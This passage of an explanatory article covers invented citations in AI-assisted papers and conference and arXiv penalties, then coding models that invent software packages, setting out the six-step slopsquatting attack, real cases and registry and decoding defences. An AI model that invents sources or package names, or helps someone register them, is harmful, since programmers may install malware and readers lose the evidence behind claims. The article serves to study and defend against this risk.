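Ansari proposes checking references at submission, as many conferences already do for plagiarism, and giving authors the results before review so they can correct mistakes. This would probably produce the most accurate reference lists, but it would also let careless authors remove the evidence of their carelessness. A conference that uses fake references to decide which authors to distrust therefore has a reason to check without warning them.

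NeurIPS has so far put the duty on authors. Its 2026 handbook makes them responsible for all text, figures and references. It says that invented citations violate the code of conduct, but that passage sets no specific penalty. For breaches of the separate code of ethics, the handbook lists measures including revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions and passing their names to other conferences.

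### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has gone further and punishes the authors themselves. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X in May 2026. In the posts, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, he wrote that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". If a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked a model's output, the authors cannot submit anything for a year. An invented reference counts as such evidence. So does a chatbot's comment left in the text, or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

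According to Tay's description of the announcement, banned authors can return after the year only with papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. The restriction typically ends after three such papers.

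arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but not people whose names somebody added without asking them. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, it would leave the main punishment to the collaboration instead of banning everyone on the list.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson's account supports their doubts. He said that suitable tools exist but take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date because AI changes and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

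Early signs from the next round of conferences are not encouraging. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, October 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers that still contained placeholders or notes about missing results. One submission states that all its values are "simulated placeholder results" and should be replaced with real ones. Shah cautions that such notes do not prove that AI wrote the papers or that the experiments were never run. Thirty papers are also very few among the many thousands submitted to ICLR and posted on arXiv. But the ICLR authors submitted their papers months after the conference had desk-rejected papers for invented references, and they evidently had not read their own text to the end.

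### Should one fake reference sink a paper?

The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, authors might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

In a statistics blog post titled *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) describes a friend who was rushing to meet a deadline. The friend gave a chatbot a complete and correct reference list and asked it only to fix the formatting. The chatbot added a paper that does not exist and listed the friend among its authors.

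Jessica still disagrees with the board. She thinks conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, even if there is only one and the rest of the paper is sound, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. Authors who let a chatbot handle their references and leave no time to check them either do not know that chatbots make things up or do not care enough about getting the facts right. Machine-learning researchers can hardly claim they didn't know. She cares less about whether NeurIPS retracts or corrects the 53 papers than about whether it shows that it will not tolerate more papers like them.

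Ansari makes a related argument against calling these errors harmless. A reader can still find the right paper if a reference misspells "Smith", but not if the paper does not exist. An invented reference leaves the reader without the evidence for the claim, and it may credit real people with work they never did.

One reader of Jessica's post replied that authors often cite a source only because convention demands it, as when a medical paper cites a study to show that a disease is bad. This reader would judge a fake by how much the sentence needed a source. That seems fair, but somebody who knows the field would have to read the passage around every fake, and ICLR already needed three people to establish that a reference did not exist. A rule that ignores the context takes much less work to apply and is easy for authors to understand.

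The NeurIPS board is right that an invented reference does not by itself make a paper's findings wrong. But reviewers do not rerun the experiments, so they have to trust that the authors were careful, and an invented reference is a reason to trust them less. How much less is unclear. arXiv's rejected manuscripts contain more fakes than its accepted ones, which suggests that fakes and other faults tend to occur together, but reviewers gave high marks to some of the ICLR papers with fakes. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably written by AI or with heavy use of it, but that estimate relies on software that often makes mistakes. A better test would be to rerun the experiments in a sample of affected papers and in similar papers with clean references.

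Until someone does that, rejecting a submission over a confirmed fake seems reasonable. The authors lose some months but can submit the paper elsewhere. Retracting a published paper over one invented reference that supports nothing important is harder to justify, because a correction would tell readers what they need to know.

A year's ban is a much heavier penalty, particularly for co-authors who never touched the reference list. It would also fall heavily on newcomers, who cite invented work more often. Some may never have heard of the rule, and people who have not yet published in a peer-reviewed venue would find it hardest to meet a requirement to do so first.

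### A proposal to cite less

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, doubts that better checking is the answer, but *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Spinellis, 2026) begins with a technical fix. Each paper would include a machine-readable copy of the official record for every reference that has a DOI. The conference's software would fetch the same record from the agency that registered the DOI and compare the two. It would also compare the record with the printed reference, in case a chatbot had copied the record correctly but garbled the printed text.

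Comparing each reference with the record for its DOI would expose the fakes that borrow a real paper's DOI, since the title and authors would not match. The organisers could also count the references that have no DOI and still need a person to look them up.

But Spinellis thinks most of these references should not be there, and points out that Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity has none. A long reference list used to show that an author had read the literature, because compiling one took effort. Now anyone can ask a chatbot for two citations to support a sentence, so a long list proves very little. In August 2026 he proposed that conferences stop expecting long lists and ask only for references that a specific claim needs. An archived record of an AI-assisted literature search, with its queries and results, would replace much of the usual survey of earlier work.

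The Einstein example is weaker than it looks, because his readers had far less literature to keep track of. Many readers also use a paper's survey of earlier work to find their way into a subject, and a log of search queries would be a poor substitute. Someone would still have to check the archived search, since a language model could misdescribe the papers it found. The case for shorter reference lists is stronger. A reviewer could realistically look up ten references, and if each supported a claim that mattered, it would be hard to argue that a fake one was harmless.

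## How often do coding models invent software packages?

An invented paper can go unnoticed in a reference list for years, but a program that needs a nonexistent package usually stops with an error the first time somebody runs it. Researchers therefore mostly measure the problem before the code is run, by asking models for code and checking whether the packages it names exist. Their results show how often models invent packages, while the counts from courts and journals show how often people left invented citations in their filings and papers.

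### The first large study

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, and code alone does not always show which packages it needs. The team therefore asked each model twice per sample to list the packages, once after giving it the code and once after giving it the original question. They compared the names with the contents of PyPI and npm in January 2024.

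The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. These mentions included 205,474 different invented names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

OpenAI made all three of the commercial models, including GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate of the 16 at 3.59%. The other 13 were open models, so the overall rate is close to theirs. Spracklen and colleagues presented the study at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2025. Stronger models had already appeared by then, and the percentages are now out of date.

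### Why repetition matters more than the rate

One of the study's smaller experiments is less dated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back every time for 43% of the prompts, only some of the time for 18%, and never for 39%.

Suppose two models each invent 4% of the packages they mention, but one makes up a new name every time while the other repeats the same few. The second model is much more useful to an attacker who registers an invented name and waits for people to install it, an attack known as slopsquatting. Asking the model again to see whether the answer changes also fails to catch invented names that it repeats.

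Making a model's output less random only partly solves the problem. The models invented packages much more often at the most random settings, but restricting them to their most likely words did not lower the rate, apparently because the invented name was the most likely answer to many questions.

The 43% figure is about right for a programmer who has just received an invented name, because that programmer is in the same position as the researchers were. It does not apply to every name a model might invent, because a name that comes up every time is far more likely to appear in the first run, and so to enter the experiment, than one that comes up once in a hundred runs.

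### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026, Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same questions to five newer models and collected one answer to each, 199,840 in all. The fourth version of the resulting paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), appeared in November. It replaces the earlier rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, which still circulate, with lower ones based on a new check of the registries.

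| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
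| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The two overall rates for each model differ because they have different denominators. Churilov found 1,098 mentions of invented packages in Claude Haiku 4.5's 39,969 answers. These made up 3.63% of the model's roughly 30,000 package mentions, a total smaller than the number of answers because many answers mentioned no packages. The 2.34% is the share of answers with at least one invented package, or about 935 answers, some of which contained several. The 1,098 mentions include only 605 different names.

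A programmer might care more about the share of answers that contain an invented package, but a model can lower that share by not answering. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of such answers, despite having the highest share of package mentions that are invented, because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Excluding those questions, about 3.1% of its answers contained an invented package, which would put it in the middle of the five models.

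Churilov concludes that the 2026 models do about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. Both studies used the same questions but collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, the lines that specify which code a program will use. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists and collected nearly four names per sample.

Asking for lists probably raised the older rates. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested four GPT and Llama models and found that they invented more when the prompt explicitly asked them to recommend outside components. The questions may also have been in the newer models' training data, since Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025. Both differences favour the newer models, yet the best of them only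 matched GPT-4 Turbo.

The clearest improvement is among open models. DeepSeek V3.2, a very large open model with 671 billion parameters, invents packages at about the same rate as its commercial rivals. Smaller open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight open models, one with only 1.3 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if the study had also counted as nonexistent the modules that come with Python, which nobody needs to install from PyPI.

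### Is Python really worse than JavaScript?

All five models in Churilov's study invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite, with average rates of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript.

But an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues found that models invented packages less often in JavaScript than in Python. They tested 11 models and counted the share of prompts that produced at least one invented package. Their results average about 15% for JavaScript and 23% for Python. They suggest that npm's size may explain the gap, because a guessed name is more likely to match a real package in a larger registry. By July 2026, npm had about 4.2 million names and PyPI had 857,000.

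If that is right, part of JavaScript's advantage is luck, because a guessed name that happens to exist does not count as invented, even if the package does something unrelated. But the explanation does not fit the 2024 results well, since npm was already much larger than Python's registry when JavaScript did worse. Churilov suggests instead that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's messier ones, but did not test this.

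### When the question contains the fake name

The questions in these studies describe a task, and the model chooses which packages to use. Models do much worse when the user asks for a nonexistent package by name.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models requests that no correct code could satisfy. Some requests named a plausible but nonexistent package or software feature. The smallest models, with up to 7 billion parameters, complied with 88% of these, and models with at least 80 billion complied with 61%. Size helped much more with mathematically impossible requests, where the rate fell from 84% to 32%.

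DeepSeek V3.2, which invented fewer than 5% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's study, failed on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For one of them, it supplied an install command, usage examples and a security tip. Models caught 86% of users' misspellings of real package names, but accepted fictional names that looked normal 94% of the time.

Small models that run on a programmer's own computer show a similar contrast. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that they invented packages at rates of 0% to 10% for routine coding questions and 40% to 73% for questions designed as bait.

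Few programmers deliberately ask for a package that does not exist, so the higher figures are a poor guide to everyday use. But someone could easily do so by accident, after getting the name from another chatbot or from a colleague who had used one. The second model would then probably give convincing instructions for a package that the first had made up.

### Where the names come from

Some invented names are blends of real ones. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes a package called react-codeshift that appeared in instructions written by a model. The model seems to have combined the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into one that sounds like a real package.

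Other errors come from confusing a module with a package. A Python program that uses the image-processing library OpenCV contains the line "import cv2", but the package to install is opencv-python. Tutorials are full of import lines, so a model can easily learn the module's name and wrongly put it in an install command.

Models also extend naming conventions too far. An npm package name can begin with its owner's name, as in @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node, one of 170 packages from OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported @opentelemetry/auto, which does not exist, then used the real package correctly on the next line. Programs built with Ember, a JavaScript framework, import modules with names like @ember/service, which look like separate packages but come inside Ember's main package.

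Some invented package names are real but belong to another language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python packages existed in JavaScript. Simple misspellings were uncommon, since only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one and almost half differed by six or more. Just 0.17% were packages that had since disappeared from PyPI.

Models from different companies also invent some of the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had made up, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. (The earlier versions of the paper gave 127.) These 104 are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study but account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Just over half of them differ by one character from the name of a registered package.

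Churilov suggests that the companies trained their models on the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. The models may also have learned the same naming conventions and extended them in the same way. The study cannot separate these causes. Either way, asking a second company's model is a poor way to check a package name, because it may have learned the same mistake.

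In the 2024 study, 81% of invented package names were each produced by only one model. Most invented names are rare and specific to one model, but a small number come up repeatedly, often in several models.

The models have some ability to tell real packages from invented ones. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three classified more than 75% of the names correctly, including names they had invented themselves. A model may therefore suggest a package that it would have rejected if asked about it directly. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B answered one question with a mixture of real and invented packages, and describes the problem as an unreliable boundary between the two.

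In an early experiment, Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. The share of packages it invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of standard coding problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### Agents that run their own code

The models Churilov tested answered each question once, without searching the web or running the code. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the Claude models ran without extended thinking. Newer models have appeared since. Many programmers now use coding agents, programs in which a model writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can choose another.

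*Slopsquatting*, a 2025 study by Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro, compared agents with ordinary models. Park first gave 100 web-development tasks to a range of models without agent tools. Most answers contained no invented packages, but some had two to four when the task called for several new libraries. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand in three coding tools. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the invention rate. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, had an even lower rate but still occasionally invented a name.

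Park chose only ten tasks, and chose them because the ordinary models had done badly on them. Some of the improvement could therefore be chance, since unusually bad results tend to improve when a test is repeated.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents actually run the install command. The paper is mainly about an attack that makes agents invent more packages, but it also tested them with ordinary instructions. In those tests, Claude Code tried to install a nonexistent package 3.3% of the time, and two open-source agents, OpenCode and OpenHands, did so about 1% of the time. The study's default model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, so Claude Code with a current Claude model should not be expected to have the same rate.

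*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found 9,595 actions that relied on something missing or invalid. About 24% of these actions involved an unavailable import or package. The team also followed 1,606 cases in which a command had failed because a module, file or other item it named was missing. The agent never retried the command in 30% of these cases. When it did recover, it typically took three steps.

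These figures do not measure how often agents invent packages, because a real package can also be missing from the agent's computer if nobody has installed it. They do show why an invented package is less likely to remain in an agent's finished code than in a chatbot's answer. This protection fails if someone has registered the invented name, because the installation then succeeds.

### Invented packages in real projects

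Agents have fewer chances to invent a package than the tests might suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to software projects. Almost 30% of the changes imported a library, but only 1.3%, or about 350, added a dependency the project did not already have. The study did not count how many of the new packages were invented.

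Nobody seems to have audited software yet the way researchers audited scientific references, by looking up millions of titles. The best evidence from real projects concerns individual package names. When Eriksen registered react-codeshift as a harmless placeholder in January 2026, 237 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, already referred to it. Eriksen traced them all to one set of changes from October 2025, which added 47 AI-written instruction files for agents to a single repository. Around 100 of the 237 were direct copies of that repository, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects.

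Counting repositories would therefore record one invented citation 237 times. Elsevier's sample reference spread in much the same way, through people who copied a document without checking its contents.

A repository can refer to a package that doesn't exist even if AI didn't invent the name. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and getting an error because nobody had registered the package name in the command. A scan of repositories for missing packages would also pick up mistakes like this one.

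## What happens when someone tries to install an invented package?

Suppose a programmer copies an install command from a chatbot's answer, but the package does not exist. The install tool, pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, requests the name from the package registry. The registry has no entry for it and returns the code 404 ("not found"), so the tool prints an error and installs nothing. Many projects also keep a list of the packages they need and install them automatically every time they build the program, so a single missing name stops the whole build.

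Installing a package automatically checks that it exists, so nobody has to remember to do it. The check is free and takes about a second. If the package doesn't exist, the person who trusted the chatbot is usually the one who has to spend a few minutes finding the right one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, by contrast, the opposing lawyers and the judge had to search for the cases ChatGPT had invented.

But the check happens only when somebody runs the command. The AI-written instructions containing react-codeshift had been on GitHub since October 2025, and Eriksen came across the name that winter. The person who gets the error message is not always the one who made the mistake, as Eriksen found with the faulty command in MikroORM's official instructions.

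### When someone has taken the name

The error protects the programmer only as long as nobody has registered the name. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and Churilov notes that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Once a stranger publishes a package under the invented name, the same command succeeds and downloads their code. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so the code may run before the programmer has opened any of its files. Otherwise it runs when the program first uses the package.

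Some tools ask for confirmation first. The npm tool npx, which downloads and runs a package in one step, shows the package's name and version and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen points out that nothing in this message distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool, and expects almost everyone to press "y".

People can also install the wrong package without an attacker being involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of packages models invent, and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model might recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package for that is tabula-py, while tabula formats plain-text tables and had its last release in November 2012. A programmer who checked only that tabula exists would install the wrong package.

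### How slopsquatting works

Churilov, following Spracklen and colleagues, breaks slopsquatting, the deliberate registration of names that models invent, into six steps:

1. The attacker puts programming questions to one or more models and collects the package names that do not exist.
2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under those names.
3. Later, a programmer asks a model a similar question.
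4. The model's answer contains one of the names.
5. The programmer's install tool fetches the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the programmer's computer.

The attacker needs no access to the model's inner workings or to the victim's computer. Publishing a package is free, so the main expense is questioning the models. Churilov estimates that collecting about 200,000 answers from five models cost $1,160. But the attacker can't control who asks a question that leads a model to invent a given name, so they have to pick names that models repeat.

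The security company Xygeni says Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" in April 2025 as a play on "typosquatting". A typosquatter registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for somebody to mistype it, whereas a slopsquatter's victim types the name exactly as the model gave it.

Dependency confusion exploits the names of companies' internal packages. A company may keep these packages in a private registry, and an attacker who guesses one of their names can publish a public package under it. If the company's install tool looks in both places, it may fetch the attacker's version. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* (2026) describes a real case in which many of the malicious packages had the version number 99.99.99. Install tools generally prefer the highest version number, and few internal packages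 have one that high.

It can be hard to tell which of these attacks the publisher of a malicious package intended. Many of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented look like misspellings of real ones, so a typosquatter might register them without consulting a model.

A large npm campaign discovered in August 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 malicious components, which the attackers published in small numbers from many accounts. According to Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype Identifies 846-Package npm Campaign Using Automated Account Creation*, the attackers generated the names from pieces of legitimate ones. Models often invent similar names. But ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) describes the technique as typosquatting,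 which is the safer label unless someone shows that models recommend those packages.

### Two harmless tests

The best-known experiment began when Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, was testing how often four models invented packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), he singles out the name huggingface-cli. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool with that name, but programmers install it through a package called huggingface_hub. Nobody had registered huggingface-cli on PyPI.

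Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name huggingface-cli. Security scanners and copying services download new packages automatically, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads were automatic. In three months, huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. The installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included installing huggingface-cli.

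*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads for about the same period and says it is unclear whether AI-generated code caused them. That doubt matters more than the exact number, because anyone who knew the tool's name could have guessed the wrong install command without asking a chatbot. Automated builds can also install the same package hundreds of times, so 30,000 downloads could come from far fewer people.

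Lanyado's experiment showed that an unknown person can register such a name and have thousands of computers fetch the package. The security company Aikido says Lanyado proved that the strategy works, but the experiment did not show how many of those computers fetched the package because of a model. The package was empty, so nobody was harmed.

Eriksen's placeholder for react-codeshift, the invented name found in 237 repositories, had far fewer downloads. A package that nobody wants usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and copying services, and then none. This one got about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days.

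Eriksen attributes the later downloads to AI agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but a download count does not show who requested the package, and there were only 12 downloads in five days. The repositories included no major projects, which may explain why so few people or agents ran the command. The downloads again caused no harm.

### Has anyone used it in a real attack?

The strongest evidence of a malicious case comes from Churilov's study, in which a model invented an npm package name in April 2026 that nobody had registered. Somebody later registered it, a public database of malicious packages listed it, and npm replaced it with an empty placeholder. Churilov does not try to infer why the attacker chose the name, and reports no victims.

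At least 23 more of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. These are weaker evidence of slopsquatting because the malicious packages came first. The attackers may have been typosquatting, and the models may have learned some of the names from text written while the packages were available. But the finding shows that a model can keep recommending a package after the registry has removed it as malware.

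Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, recounts a near miss at the software company Softjourn. An engineer's coding agent recommended a package whose name the model had made up and an attacker had registered. Softjourn requires its staff to check every package that an AI recommends, so the engineer looked at its GitHub repository, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package. The story is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than a package that other people can examine.

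*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have also exploited hallucinations to run their own code through several popular AI assistants.

None of these accounts identifies a person or company that installed malware because a model had invented its name. Such a victim would be hard to find because the computer's records would show an ordinary installation, and the programmer might not remember where the package's name came from.

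### Blocking names at the registry

A registry can stop attackers from using an invented name by refusing to let anyone register it. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants, such as a hyphen in place of an underscore, as the same name. Churilov sent PyPI's security team a list of names that all five models had invented, including 121 for Python. The team replied that its rules left 41 of the 121, about a third, open to registration. A few of the others were already safe because they belonged to existing packages.

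When npm removes malware, it can publish an empty placeholder so that nobody else can take the name. All 13 npm names with a history of malware in Churilov's study had one. A programmer who follows a model's suggestion to install one of these names gets an empty package, and the program fails without doing any damage. But npm adds a placeholder only after somebody has found the malware. The security company Socket reviewed 18 npm names from Churilov's list and judged that an outsider could still register 12. Only one of the other six had a placeholder.

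Four of the six were safe because their names started with an organisation's own prefix, such as @ember/, and npm lets only that organisation publish packages under it. Lanyado found similar protection for Microsoft's .NET platform and Google's programming language Go. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "AWSSDK", which models often used in the names they invented. Go has no central registry. Its package names are web addresses, and many of the invented ones pointed to a domain or GitHub account that already had an owner.

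Ownership rules are more useful than a list of banned names because they also cover names that no model has invented yet. A banned list would have to be very long, and blocking the roughly 200,000 names that Spracklen and colleagues collected would prevent legitimate programmers from using some good ones.

### Stopping the model from writing the name

Restricting what a model can write after "pip install" can also prevent it from producing an invented name. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each possible next token against a list of 706,618 names from PyPI, and sets the token's probability to zero if no name on the list begins with the resulting text. After "opencv-", for instance, the model can write "python", because opencv-python is a real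 package. The model can end the name only when what it has written is a complete name on the list.

The team tested PackMonitor on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from 3–8% to zero. Answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer on average, and the models' scores on a standard programming test did not change.

The design almost guarantees the zero, because the experiment used the same kind of list to restrict the names and to judge them. The result applies only to pip install commands in a chat. A model could still put an invented name in an import line or a project's list of packages, and the team did not test coding agents. The method also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which customers of commercial chatbots normally don't have.

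Forcing a model to choose a real package name does not ensure that it chooses the right one. For a PDF task, PackMonitor would accept tabula, which is a real package but the wrong one. The restriction can also change how many packages a model recommends. CodeLlama, one of the five models, recommended 1,004 packages without the restriction and 1,514 with it.

Most other methods try to make invented names less likely instead of impossible. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven of them on eight small open models. Retrieval gave the largest average improvement. It searches the registry for packages relevant to the question and adds five of them to the prompt. Across four programming languages, it reduced the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. Asking the model to review and correct its own answer reduced the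 share to 25.6%, as did making the model always choose its most likely token.

The averages don't show the large difference between languages. The study also tested prompts that asked for a nonexistent package by name. The table gives the results for Python and JavaScript, with each of the eight models weighted equally.

| Type of prompt | No defence | Retrieval | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, ordinary task | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% |
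| JavaScript, ordinary task | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% |
| Python, asks for a fake package | 73.3% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| JavaScript, asks for a fake package | 76.2% | 57.8% | 57.3% |

Retrieval halved the rate for ordinary Python tasks but made seven of the eight models worse at ordinary JavaScript tasks. The study suggests that the npm search index or the search settings, which were the same for every model and language, may be to blame. A company should therefore test retrieval on its own models and languages before adopting it. All eight models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to the large commercial models that most programmers use.

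Developers can also change the model itself. Liu, Zhao and colleagues adjusted a small part of three open models to favour real package names over invented ones. When they asked the edited models to recommend packages for new tasks, the share of invented names fell by 65.4%. It fell by 34.0% when the models wrote pip install commands and by 12.8% when they wrote code. The result for code may be the most relevant, since that is mostly what programmers want.

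### Defences that a hostile package can pass

PackMonitor, retrieval and the edited models all steer towards names that a registry lists. A malicious package is listed as soon as an attacker registers it, so none of these methods would reject it for being malicious. Retrieval could help the attacker, because it adds packages from the registry to the prompt, and anyone can publish a package with an attractive description. ThaiCERT reports that the attackers in the August npm campaign used AI to write theirs.

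If PackMonitor's list is out of date, it gives some accidental protection because it leaves out recently registered malicious packages. It also leaves out new legitimate packages, and the team recommends updating it regularly. A company could instead supply a list of packages its own staff have approved. This would be much safer, since the staff would have examined each package before any model could recommend it, but they would have to keep up with what programmers need.

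Waiting periods apply the same idea to installation. Some install tools can refuse any version published within, say, the past week, which gives security companies time to find malware before most people can install it. This rule would probably have stopped the package in the Softjourn story. It doesn't stop malware that nobody finds in time, and a slopsquatter can wait until the period ends.

Many projects also use a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package and usually a digital fingerprint of its contents. Later installations fetch the same files or fail. This prevents an attacker from substituting a different package afterwards, as in dependency confusion. But if a programmer has installed a slopsquatted package, the lockfile records that one, and colleagues who use the lockfile will install it too. Neither the PackMonitor experiments nor the August comparison tested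 waiting periods or lockfiles, so it is unclear how much either would reduce slopsquatting.

Lanyado recommends checking when a package first appeared, how well its owners maintain it and how many people use it. These checks would catch a hurried attack, but popularity can mislead. After three months, Lanyado's empty package had tens of thousands of downloads and might have looked well established. An agent that approves its own installations skips these checks unless its developer has built them in.

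Users are usually better off starting with the software they want and finding the install command in its official documentation. Hugging Face's instructions, for example, name huggingface_hub, whatever a chatbot recommends. This approach would have failed for MikroORM because its own instructions were faulty.

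## Why is it easier to check that a source exists than what it says?

A search can show in seconds that a court decision or paper exists, but someone has to read it to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Similarly, installing the package tabula shows that it exists, but not that it is the wrong package for reading PDF files.

### What a failed search proves

Finding a source in one database proves that it exists, even if other databases lack it. A failed search is weaker evidence, because a real source may be missing from the database. It proves that the source doesn't exist only if the database is complete.

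Computer scientists call the belief that a database is complete in this way the closed-world assumption, a term Raymond Reiter introduced in 1978. The assumption is justified for an airline's timetable, because if no flight is listed at three o'clock, there isn't one, but not for a telephone directory, which leaves out many people who have telephones.

A package registry such as PyPI is a complete list of the packages people can install from it. Commercial case-law databases are nearly complete, but free ones have larger gaps. Liu and colleagues checked 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021 against CourtListener and found no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of the unmatched citations used a number that Westlaw or Lexis had assigned, so CourtListener may have held some of the decisions without those numbers.

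Bibliographic indexes are more like the telephone directory, because nobody has to report a new work to them.

A researcher can still disprove some references by searching a smaller, complete list, such as a journal's table of contents. If a reference gives a volume and pages, and those pages contain a different article, the cited one isn't there, even if the indexes are incomplete. An invented reference is therefore easier to disprove when it contains more detail. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), which compares papers from four major venues in 2021 and 2025, counts only references that a search of the cited journal or proceedings could disprove. It leaves out websites and blogs because nobody can show that a web page never existed.

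A successful search can also mislead if the software accepts a loose match. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), a program confirmed 16 citations from proofs that language models had written, but matched some of them to the wrong papers. It matched one to a paper on gravitational waves, apparently because an author's surname was the same. The cited works were real, but a program that matches this loosely could also accept an invented one.

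Xu and colleagues required the cited title to be at least 90% similar to a title in a database, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. A stricter rule would reject more mistyped citations of real papers, and a looser rule would accept more invented ones.

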